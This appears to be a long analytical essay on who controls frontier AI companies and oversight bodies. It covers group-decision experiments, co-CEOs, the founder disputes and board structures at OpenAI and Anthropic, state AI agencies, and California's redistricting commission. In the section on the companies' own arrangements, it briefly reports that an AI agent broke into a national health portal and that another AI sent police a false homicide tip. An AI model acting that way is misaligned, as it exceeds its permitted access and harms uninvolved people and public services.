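A group of fit people also has to make good decisions in reasonable time. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, came away from its meetings thinking committees were slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested this on 100 students at Princeton. A computer drew balls from an urn that began half red and half blue, then at some point became 70% one colour. The students had to name that colour, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of five, and lost a point for each draw they waited after the change.

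Individuals were wrong 15.7% of the time and groups 10.7%, though the gap shrank to about 3 points once both had practiced. Groups needed about as many draws as individuals. Requiring unanimity didn't increase that number, because once three or four members agreed, the others usually went along. The researchers believe groups took more time, but they didn't measure it.

A second experiment, in which students set interest rates for a simulated economy, gave similar results. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated it with 252 students at Berkeley. Groups averaged 86.6 out of 100, and individuals averaged 81.1. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. In some groups, the member who had scored best alone served as leader, broke ties and earned double. These groups did no better than groups without a leader.

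Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot found in *Committees Versus Individuals* that groups did better than individuals partly because they cancelled out bad play and partly because members learned from each other. But everyone in these experiments wanted the group to score well. A dishonest member who wants a bad decision may be much harder to outvote than an honest one who has made a mistake, especially if the others tend to go along.

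### Two chief executives

Companies sometimes appoint two chief executives, who can block each other if they have equal power. If each independently has a 20% chance of being unfit, there is a 4% chance that both are and a 36% chance that at least one is. Only 1.2% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad American stock index, had co-chief executives in September 2025, according to *The Rise of Co-CEOs* (Egan, 2025).

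*Is It Time to Consider Co-CEOs?* (Feigen, Jenkins and Warendh, 2022) looked at 87 listed companies and found average shareholder returns of 9.5% a year under co-chief executives, compared with 6.9% for the relevant market indexes. About four in ten of the companies did worse than their index. The authors, who are consultants, advise caution because there are so few cases. Companies that were already doing well may also have been more willing to try co-chief executives.

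They think these partnerships work best when the two people have different skills, separate areas of responsibility and an agreed way to settle disputes. This arrangement is closer to divided powers than to joint command. *Who's in charge here?*, by Krause, Priem and Love, offers some support for this view. Among 71 pairs at American companies, performance was better when one partner had more power than the other, until the gap became very large. Having a clear senior partner may be good for profits, but it weakens the protection a second chief executive provides if the senior one is dangerous. Neither study measured abuse of power.

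### Sharing the blame

The five-member calculation assumes that joining a group doesn't make anyone behave worse. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, found that it can. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number, then a partner did the same. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, they earned nothing. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the 20 pairs reported matches 82% of the time. People who played both roles alone reported matches 55% of the time.

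Dishonesty also seemed to spread within pairs. In five pairs, the first player reported a six in all 20 rounds, and all five partners reported a match every time, compared with only a third of the other partners. The numbers are small, and a replication by other researchers found a similar but weaker effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*. But *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled experiments with 10,923 people and also found that people lied more when their partners did, and that lying increased over time. A group that starts with one unfit member may therefore end up with several.

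People lied less in these experiments when it harmed a third party. In Weisel and Shalvi's game, only the researchers lost money. Verbel (2024), in *Easier Together*, made other players pay, using three games with 174 students at Nottingham:

| Game | Who gains | Who loses | Share willing to be corrupt as the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a bribe | Official 20, briber 20 | Third player 40 | 59% |
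| Embezzling alone, same outcome | Official 20, another player 20 | Third player 40 | 50% |
| Embezzling alone, losses shared | Official 20 | Two other players 10 each | 60% |

Verbel attributes the 9-point difference between the first two games to shared responsibility. In her model, the weight a person gives to other people's welfare is

θ = θ₀ + *vr*

Here θ₀ is how much the person cares regardless of their responsibility, *r* is their share of the responsibility, and *v* is how much that share matters to them. A joint decision lowers *r* and therefore θ. But the last game shows that how losses fall on others matters about as much as having an accomplice.

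The bribe also needed two willing people. Of the students, 61% would offer a bribe and 59% would accept one, so a randomly matched pair would complete the deal only about 36% of the time, while an official acting alone would embezzle 50% of the time. Requiring two people therefore reduced corruption, even though each person was more willing to be corrupt when someone else shared the decision. This protection would be weaker if the two could choose each other.

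Paying members differently may help too. When Weisel and Shalvi gave the second player a fixed €1 per round, reported matches fell from 82% to about 42%. A leadership group could similarly include people whose pay doesn't depend on the organisation's growth.

Another remedy for unclear responsibility is to record how each member voted and why, and to publish the record once secrecy is no longer needed. In Verbel's terms, this should raise *r*, though her experiment didn't test it. Swiss ministers do nearly the opposite. They deliberate in private and then defend the joint decision in public, which makes compromise easier but prevents outsiders from knowing who resisted a bad decision.

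### Acting in an emergency

A group that has to meet and vote may be too slow if, say, someone is stealing a model's weights. Collective governments can move fast when they must. In March 2023, for example, the Swiss Federal Council used emergency powers over a weekend to help the bank UBS take over its failing rival Credit Suisse. But some AI emergencies might leave only minutes to respond.

One solution is to let any member pause a model for, say, two days, and let a majority end the pause early or extend it. There is a 67% chance that at least one of five members is unfit and might misuse this power, so the group would also need to limit how often each member can use it. Requiring two members to agree to a pause would lower the chance of misuse to 26% but take longer. Where a sudden shutdown would be dangerous, as in a hospital, the group should agree in advance on a safe way to reduce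 the system's use. The emergency power should only ever let a member stop things, because a power to start them would give an ambitious member a reason to declare emergencies.

### The unofficial leader

Equal votes don't guarantee equal influence. Blinder and Morgan cite an estimate that when Arthur Burns chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, his views on interest rates carried about as much weight as those of the rest of its rate-setting committee combined. If one of five leaders had that much weight, the chance that unfit members could act on their own would double to about 12%. The chance that they could block a decision would be 20%, the same as with a single leader.

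Some chairs restrain themselves, as Mervyn King did when he let his colleagues outvote him as governor of the Bank of England, partly to show that its committee really decided by majority. But a group that needs protection from its chair can't rely on the chair's restraint. It can rotate the chair and let any member put an item on the agenda. Most importantly, the chair should have no say over the other members' appointment, pay or dismissal. In Blinder and Morgan's experiments, groups without a leader did just as well as those with one, so weakening the chair may not make a group's decisions much worse, although the leaders in those experiments had few powers. Members also need their own staff and direct access to the AI systems, because a chair who controls what the others know can often get their votes without pressuring them.

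## How AI companies choose and remove the people in control

Nobody elected or screened the people who run the leading AI companies. A founder is chief executive at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google hired its chief executive, but its two founders still hold more than half the shareholder votes.

Several of these founders said they took charge because someone worse would otherwise do it, a reason Plato thought respectable. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nothing was likely to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. They started OpenAI with others later that year. In 2020 and 2021 a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, after disagreements over how seriously OpenAI took safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. All of them may have been sincere, but the same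 argument has helped to start three companies that compete to build the technology their founders worried about.

### The founders' quarrel of 2017

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that a charity couldn't raise enough money to build AGI, and they discussed setting up a company. The main question was who would control it. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the board and the chief executive job. Musk wrote at the time that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to a dozen or more members.

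On 20 September Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and another founder, Greg Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk had said he didn't want that, but Sutskever thought he had shown during the negotiation how much control mattered to him. Sutskever argued that they had founded OpenAI partly because they feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and complained that Altman's reasons kept changing.

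Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. He said the others could either leave and start their own company or keep OpenAI a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. According to an email that an adviser sent Musk two days later, Altman also said he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company controlled by the non-profit, with Altman as chief executive.

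These emails are better evidence than interviews, because the writers were bargaining with one another and did not expect the public to read them. Sutskever reasonably judged Musk by what he insisted on rather than by what he said he wanted. But Sutskever and Brockman stood to gain more say if Musk had less. The public has only the emails that the two sides chose to publish or had to produce in court.

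Musk sued in 2024. He claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its mission by adding a for-profit arm, while the other founders said he had known about the plans all along (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk said Altman "stole a charity", and OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "a case of sour grapes" (Semafor, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). They also called it a tactic to slow down a competitor, which Musk denied (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*).

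Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's foundation (Ruwitch, 2026). In May 2026 a jury took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge agreed with the jury and said in court that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, DW reports. Musk said he would appeal.

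The case shows how hard it is to remove a company's leader through the courts. Even a billionaire with a competing company failed, because he missed a deadline. His lawsuit fits Madison's idea that ambition should counteract ambition, but a rival has his own reasons for wanting the other side to lose.

### Who can remove whom today

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who controls those people |
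|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A board of seven | A trust appoints four directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| OpenAI | The company's board | A foundation, whose directors choose their own successors |
| Google | The board of its parent company, Alphabet | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have just over half the votes |
| Meta | The board | Mark Zuckerberg, with about three fifths of the votes |
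| SpaceX | The board | Musk, with about four fifths of the votes before SpaceX absorbed xAI |

The last three companies use supervoting shares, whose extra votes let holders control a company without owning most of it. Zuckerberg owns less than a sixth of Meta. Its outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, but Zuckerberg has voted the proposals down. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Meta and SpaceX have the kind of structure Sutskever objected to in 2017, in which one person can have the final say.

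### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, divides control between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and a company owned by seven founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Neither that share nor the trust's share brings its holder any profit.

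According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote to one-year terms, renewable without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. One of the trust's four directors needs an additional approval.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Only one of them, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026, so the trust has had plenty of turnover without a term limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the other trustees by then were the economist Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty.

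According to Anthropic's IPO filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They also get advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

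A vacant board seat can shift control of a company. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably be a conflict, but a vote on releasing a model might not be.

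The founders vote their share as a group. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, Lichtenberg reports. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. So four founders can control the general vote today, and two could control it when only three are left. If each founder has an independent 20% chance of being unfit, as in the earlier example of five leaders, the chance of an unfit majority is about 3% with seven founders and about 10% with three. Independence is a generous assumption, because the founders chose to start a company together and two of them are siblings. If there is an even chance that all seven are alike, either all fit or all unfit, the figure for seven rises to about 12%.

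The filing leaves Ben Mann out of the group, though Anthropic says it's "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' share disappears, the board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Mistakes in choosing directors will then take longer to correct, and the founders will no longer be able to outvote everyone else.

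It is less clear who would win if the trust and the founders disagreed. Formally, the trust's four directors could dismiss the chief executive even if every founder objected. But the trust's original design allowed large enough majorities of shareholders to change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's employees hold a special class of shares with votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them.

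### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose against profit. Stokel-Walker (2026) describes the new structure in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26% of the company. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

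Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in models, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates makes the final decision about release.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's. When the new structure took effect, Altman was a director of the foundation, so he sat on the board that could replace the people with the power to dismiss him. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but worries that directors who sit on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled" by the profits.

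In September 2026, OpenAI's foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who openly doubts that the industry is safe enough, to its board and safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to make that risk acceptable. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify. His appointment suggests that the board did not want only flatterers, though he has one vote on the foundation's board and none on the company's.

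The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce conditions they negotiated with OpenAI, which gives the foundation some outside support. But an expert told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's old board could also dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 four of its six members, Sutskever and three outsiders, voted to dismiss Altman. The board announced on 17 November that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public almost no details.

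Microsoft soon offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman got his job back four days after losing it, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but not, in Madison's terms, the means to make the dismissal last. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money, and could have rebuilt most of the company elsewhere. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Money wasn't necessarily their only motive, since many admired Altman and the board had given them little reason to think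 he had done anything seriously wrong.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The review found that a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman led to it, rather than concern about safety. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers and had not expected such turmoil, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. When the summary came out, Altman said he should have handled a conflict with one director "with more grace and care". Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, later said that he had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, responded by citing the review.

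Without the full review, outsiders can't tell whether the old board was right about Altman. The crisis does show that to remove a popular chief executive, a board needs, besides a majority, a reason it can make public, a successor the staff will accept, and investors who will at least wait. OpenAI's board named two interim chief executives in three days, and the staff accepted neither as a replacement.

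*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from May 2024, cited the crisis at OpenAI as a warning that real power in an AI company may not match formal power. Anthropic's suppliers are a possible example. Two of them, Amazon and Google, owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the listing, all in shares with no general vote. But some suppliers' contracts affect when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic, though they could in a crisis like OpenAI's.

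### What employees can do

OpenAI's staff used their power to save a leader's job, but employees have also used such power to oppose their leaders. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract expire.

Staff have this power because they are hard to replace, which may not last. Christiano mentions an OpenAI prediction that within 18 months AI could do all of the company's research. If the prediction were right, threats to resign would be much less effective, whether staff wanted to protect the chief executive or restrain him.

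Employees are easier to influence than a board of outsiders. Managers decide whom to hire and promote, and owning shares gives staff a reason to want fast growth. Anthropic's employee votes have this weakness, since the company decides who its employees are.

Another problem with the OpenAI letter was that everyone could see who had signed. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. A secret ballot, run by someone outside the company, would give a board better information about what staff think. The board could hold one before dismissing a chief executive, though the news would almost certainly leak. It could also hold one every year, so that a vote didn't signal a crisis.

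### Drawing trustees by lot

Anthropic's trust would be the easiest place to try a lottery. The trustees had an empty seat when the company listed. They already appoint by majority vote, so three of the four could agree to name, say, ten qualified people and appoint whichever one a public draw selected, without changing any document. Two trustees could block the plan.

Binding future trustees would require changing the trust agreement. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected most changes to come from the trustees together with either the board or the shareholders. The founders now control most general votes, so they might be able to block such a change, depending on the agreement's terms. Those terms have been hard for outsiders to check. A few days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust worked under undisclosed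 rules.

A random draw would stop a majority of trustees from choosing people who think like them. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee under an exemption from Nasdaq rules. The committee gets advance notice of candidates, which isn't a veto but lets a founder lobby against them. A draw would make that notice harmless, because lobbying can't change the result.

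Choosing trustees by random draw might leave the trust without a skill it needs. Mowshowitz already thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. It would help to draw different seats from different lists, including one of safety researchers, but that list could be short. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees before he joined OpenAI's foundation, which suggests that both organisations are looking for the same few people. If the trustees wrote the lists, they would keep much of the control that the draw was supposed to remove. Universities or scientific academies could supply some of the names.

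### Limiting a chief executive's term

A board that can dismiss a chief executive can also limit how long one serves. At Anthropic, the trust appoints four of the seven directors, enough to adopt a limit by resolution. OpenAI's foundation could appoint directors who had agreed to one. But a later board could repeal the resolution just as easily. A limit in the company's charter would be safer, but at Anthropic it would normally need a shareholder vote, which the founders could defeat. At Meta or SpaceX, such a limit would need the consent of the person it applied to.

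A four-year term limit would already have removed the founders who run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, while an eight-year limit would have removed only Zuckerberg and Musk. The shorter limit fits the evidence that technology executives' ideas become outdated quickly, but it would have removed the leaders whom staff and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic most wanted to keep. It also wouldn't necessarily end a founder's power. A former chief executive of Anthropic might still help to direct the founders' 50.1%, unless leaving the job also meant leaving the group.

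The closest thing to a term limit at any of these companies is Anthropic's rule that the founders' share ends when too few founders remain. The rule sets no date, so seven people in their thirties and forties could keep control for decades. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asks companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing. Anthropic could set a similar deadline and let shareholders other than the founders vote on extending it. The founders would have to agree, and investors who bought shares knowing the rules have little power to make them.

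### Joint authority over releases

OpenAI comes closest to joint control of releases, because its safety committee can stop what the chief executive approves. But a release goes ahead unless the committee acts. For example, if there is a 20% chance that the chief executive is unfit and would release a dangerous model, and the committee learns of the danger in time in only half of such cases, there is a 10% chance that the model is released.

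A better rule would require the committee's signature before every major release. A committee that knew too little could then withhold its signature until it learned more. OpenAI could write this rule into its Preparedness Framework without a shareholder vote, and the foundation could press for it by choosing directors who support it. Altman could resist, and so could directors who feared delays. The rule would be useless if members signed without reading the evidence, and their approval might even make a bad release easier to defend.

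At Anthropic, even the present rule for who decides on dangerous releases is unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit statement in the prospectus that the board makes that decision. Under the company's October 2024 safety policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether safeguards were good enough. They formally shared authority, but the officer was Jared Kaplan, another founder. Kaplan now also belongs to the group that holds the founders' share.

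Anthropic could give the second signature to the board's safety and risk committee. The trust chose both people who were on the committee in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. A resolution by four directors would be enough to make the change. The main drawback would be delay, since two busy outsiders can't judge a model without their own technical staff, and a rival might release first while they waited for answers. The ordinary process is probably enough for small updates that the company can withdraw within an hour, but a release of model weights should always need both signatures.

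### Vetting people with access to models

Companies can vet their engineers without asking shareholders, because management can change the security policy and new employment contracts, subject to the laws on medical tests and privacy. Suppose 200 people at a company can copy its model weights, and 5% of them are dangerous. Suppose the company also has the 80% accurate test from the earlier example, which is better than any real one. The test would flag 8 of the 10 dangerous people and 38 of the 190 harmless ones. That evidence is too weak to justify dismissing all 46, but the company could limit what they can do alone while it investigates each case. It could also require two people to approve any copying of weights, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the test.

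Because the chief executive runs the vetting, the board would have to hire the investigators who vet the chief executive and receive their reports directly. A committee of independent directors would also need the right to suspend the executive's access. The board could put these terms in the executive's contract. A new chief executive would have a reason to accept them, but a founder who already has the job could refuse, and at Meta or SpaceX the founder could replace the directors who insisted.

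Anthropic came closest to screening people for character when it chose its first trustees. It interviewed candidates, looking for "thoughtfulness, strong character" and an understanding of AI. It also barred trustees from holding a financial stake in the company, which is much easier to check than character. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. The founders went through no such process, though their character matters at least as much.

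### Founder control

Anthropic argues in its filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This claim has some support. The founders left good jobs over safety, they created a trust that can appoint most of the board, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company. Hired managers and the many investors Anthropic now has might care more about the share price. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders.

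Investors don't necessarily lose when founders hold extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with unequal votes did about 19 percentage points better than comparable stocks, while those with equal votes did 2.4 points worse. But founders with the most promising companies can demand extra votes more easily, so the votes may not have caused the better returns. A high share price also doesn't show whether anyone is abusing power.

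The pledges are better evidence than the filing's claim of a "low-ego" culture, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, because giving away money is a real sacrifice. They are weaker evidence about power, however, because the founders' share lets them keep control after giving the money away. Someone who cared a lot about power and little about wealth would find this arrangement attractive.

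The best reason for the founders to hold 50.1% of the votes, when the trust already protects the board from investors, is that the trust needs protection too. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. Outside shareholders should find this much harder to do if the founders vote against them. But if Mowshowitz is right that the founders need only the employees' help to weaken the trust, the same votes make them the people most able to do so. The trustees may hesitate to remove a founder because the trust depends on the founders for its survival.

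A founders' share with narrower voting rights would keep most of the protection. The founders could use it to block changes to the trust or to the company's public purpose, but on other matters they would vote only their ordinary shares. They would lose the power to decide every ordinary shareholder vote and to choose the three directors the trust does not appoint. Other shareholders might win those seats, but the trust would still appoint the majority of the board. Anthropic would have to amend its charter to make this change, and the founders now have enough votes to stop it.

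## How states could staff AI oversight bodies

Unlike trustees or employees, a government can fine an AI company, search its offices or take it over. But whoever runs the agency that decides when to use these powers may also want the job for the wrong reasons.

### Who picks the officials now

None of the heads of the three best-known state AI oversight bodies has a fixed term protected by law:

| Body | Who appoints the head | Term | Protection |
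|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department | None set in law | No special protection |
| UK AI Security Institute | The science and technology department | None set in law | Ordinary civil service rules |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | None set in law | A permanent career as an EU official, though the Commission can move the head to another post |

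The US center tests advanced models and supports standards for them. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. Fall resigned three months later. The department told Axios that it had always meant his appointment to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman then became acting head. According to ANSI (2026), the Senate had confirmed Raman in May, but as director of the center's parent institute.

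By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

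The House Science Committee's June draft bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would have given the center a legal basis but little independence. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The center could pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. But it could not make or enforce rules, and no government could regulate a company using information that company had given the center. The law would expire after five years.

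Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. Civil service rules make it hard for ministers to sack an official they dislike, but ministers could reorganise or close the institute without asking Parliament. The EU's AI Office is backed by stronger powers, since the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The commissioners decide on fines, so the office's head can investigate and advise but can't punish a company without their approval.

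### The companies' own arrangements

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to control models during training, name a team to prevent unintended intrusions by AI agents, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said means each company's own board, and no public authority receives the reports.

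At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director who acts on a bad audit. More independent boards may still prefer to keep bad news private. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. The company has apologised.

The White House has kept some authority for itself by setting up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering making the terms binding. After Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the Force said that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). Trump also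 floated a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but didn't say who would choose its members or what they could do.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may permit an industry body of this kind, which could give the companies some official backing.

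The companies' working group has discussed several people for chief executive and chair. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano. The group had not yet approached some of these people.

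Christiano already sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the US center. If he kept both roles, he would be helping a company, its government tester and its industry regulator. This overlap doesn't make him a bad choice, but it shows how few people have both the necessary knowledge and the companies' trust.

The new authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers and is funded by them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can remove its directors for serious misconduct. Nobody would have those powers over the AI companies' version. Its chief executive would depend on the companies for the job, and a company that disliked a ruling might leave.

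In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The reported request to the center's staff gives that argument some force. But a body that companies set up is not independent of those companies, even though the White House doesn't control it.

### Ambition and capture

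An ambitious official at an oversight body might use the power to block models, or access to them, to build a personal power base. An official might also be captured, coming to serve the industry or the head of government instead of the public.

Protecting an official from one of these dangers can make the other worse. Suppose the head of an oversight body has a 20% chance of being unfit, and the head of government has a separate 20% chance. Assume an unfit head of government replaces a fit official with a puppet if possible, and a fit one removes an unfit official. Suppose also that the legislature has a 20% chance of having an unfit majority, which behaves the same way.

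| Who can dismiss the official | Chance that the body ends up in unfit hands |
|---|---|
| The head of government alone | 20% |
| Nobody | 20% |
| The head of government and the legislature together | 10% |

Protecting an official completely from dismissal moves the risk from the politician to the official. Requiring two separate bodies to agree on a dismissal halves the risk, since a fit official loses the job only if both are unfit. A protected commission of five independent members would reduce it further, to about 6%, by the same calculation as for a company's joint leaders. These figures are optimistic, because fit politicians don't always notice an unfit official and unfit politicians tend to appoint unfit officials.

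Other safeguards involve similar trade-offs. Barring everyone who has worked for an AI company reduces the industry's influence, but the remaining officials must rely on the companies to explain their own models. Officials limited to one term don't have to please the government to be reappointed, but they will soon need another job and may favor AI companies because those companies pay well.

### California's redistricting commission

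California has combined several of these devices since 2010 to choose the people who draw its electoral districts. Politicians used to draw the districts themselves and could protect their own seats. Voters gave the job to a Citizens Redistricting Commission of 14 members, which the state chooses anew every ten years:

1. Any voter can apply who has kept the same party registration (or none) for five years and has voted in two of the last three statewide general elections. More than 20,000 people applied for the 2020 commission.
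2. The state auditor's office removes applicants with conflicts of interest. In the previous ten years, neither they nor their close family may have run for state or federal office, worked for a party or campaign, lobbied, or given a candidate a large donation.
3. Three auditors, whom the state picks by lot, choose the 60 best applicants: 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 who belong to neither party. They look for analytical skill, impartiality and an appreciation of the state's diversity.
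4. Four leaders of the legislature, two from each party, can each strike two names from each group. That leaves at least 36.
5. The state auditor draws the first eight members by lot: three Democrats, three Republicans and two others.
6. Those eight choose the last six from the remaining names, two from each group, to fill gaps in skills and background.

A map needs nine votes, including three from each group, so no party can impose one. The governor can remove a member only for serious misconduct, neglect or inability to do the job, and only if two thirds of the state senate agree. Members can't hold elected office for ten years after their appointment. That should discourage people from seeking a seat to advance a political career, which American legislative term limits failed to do.

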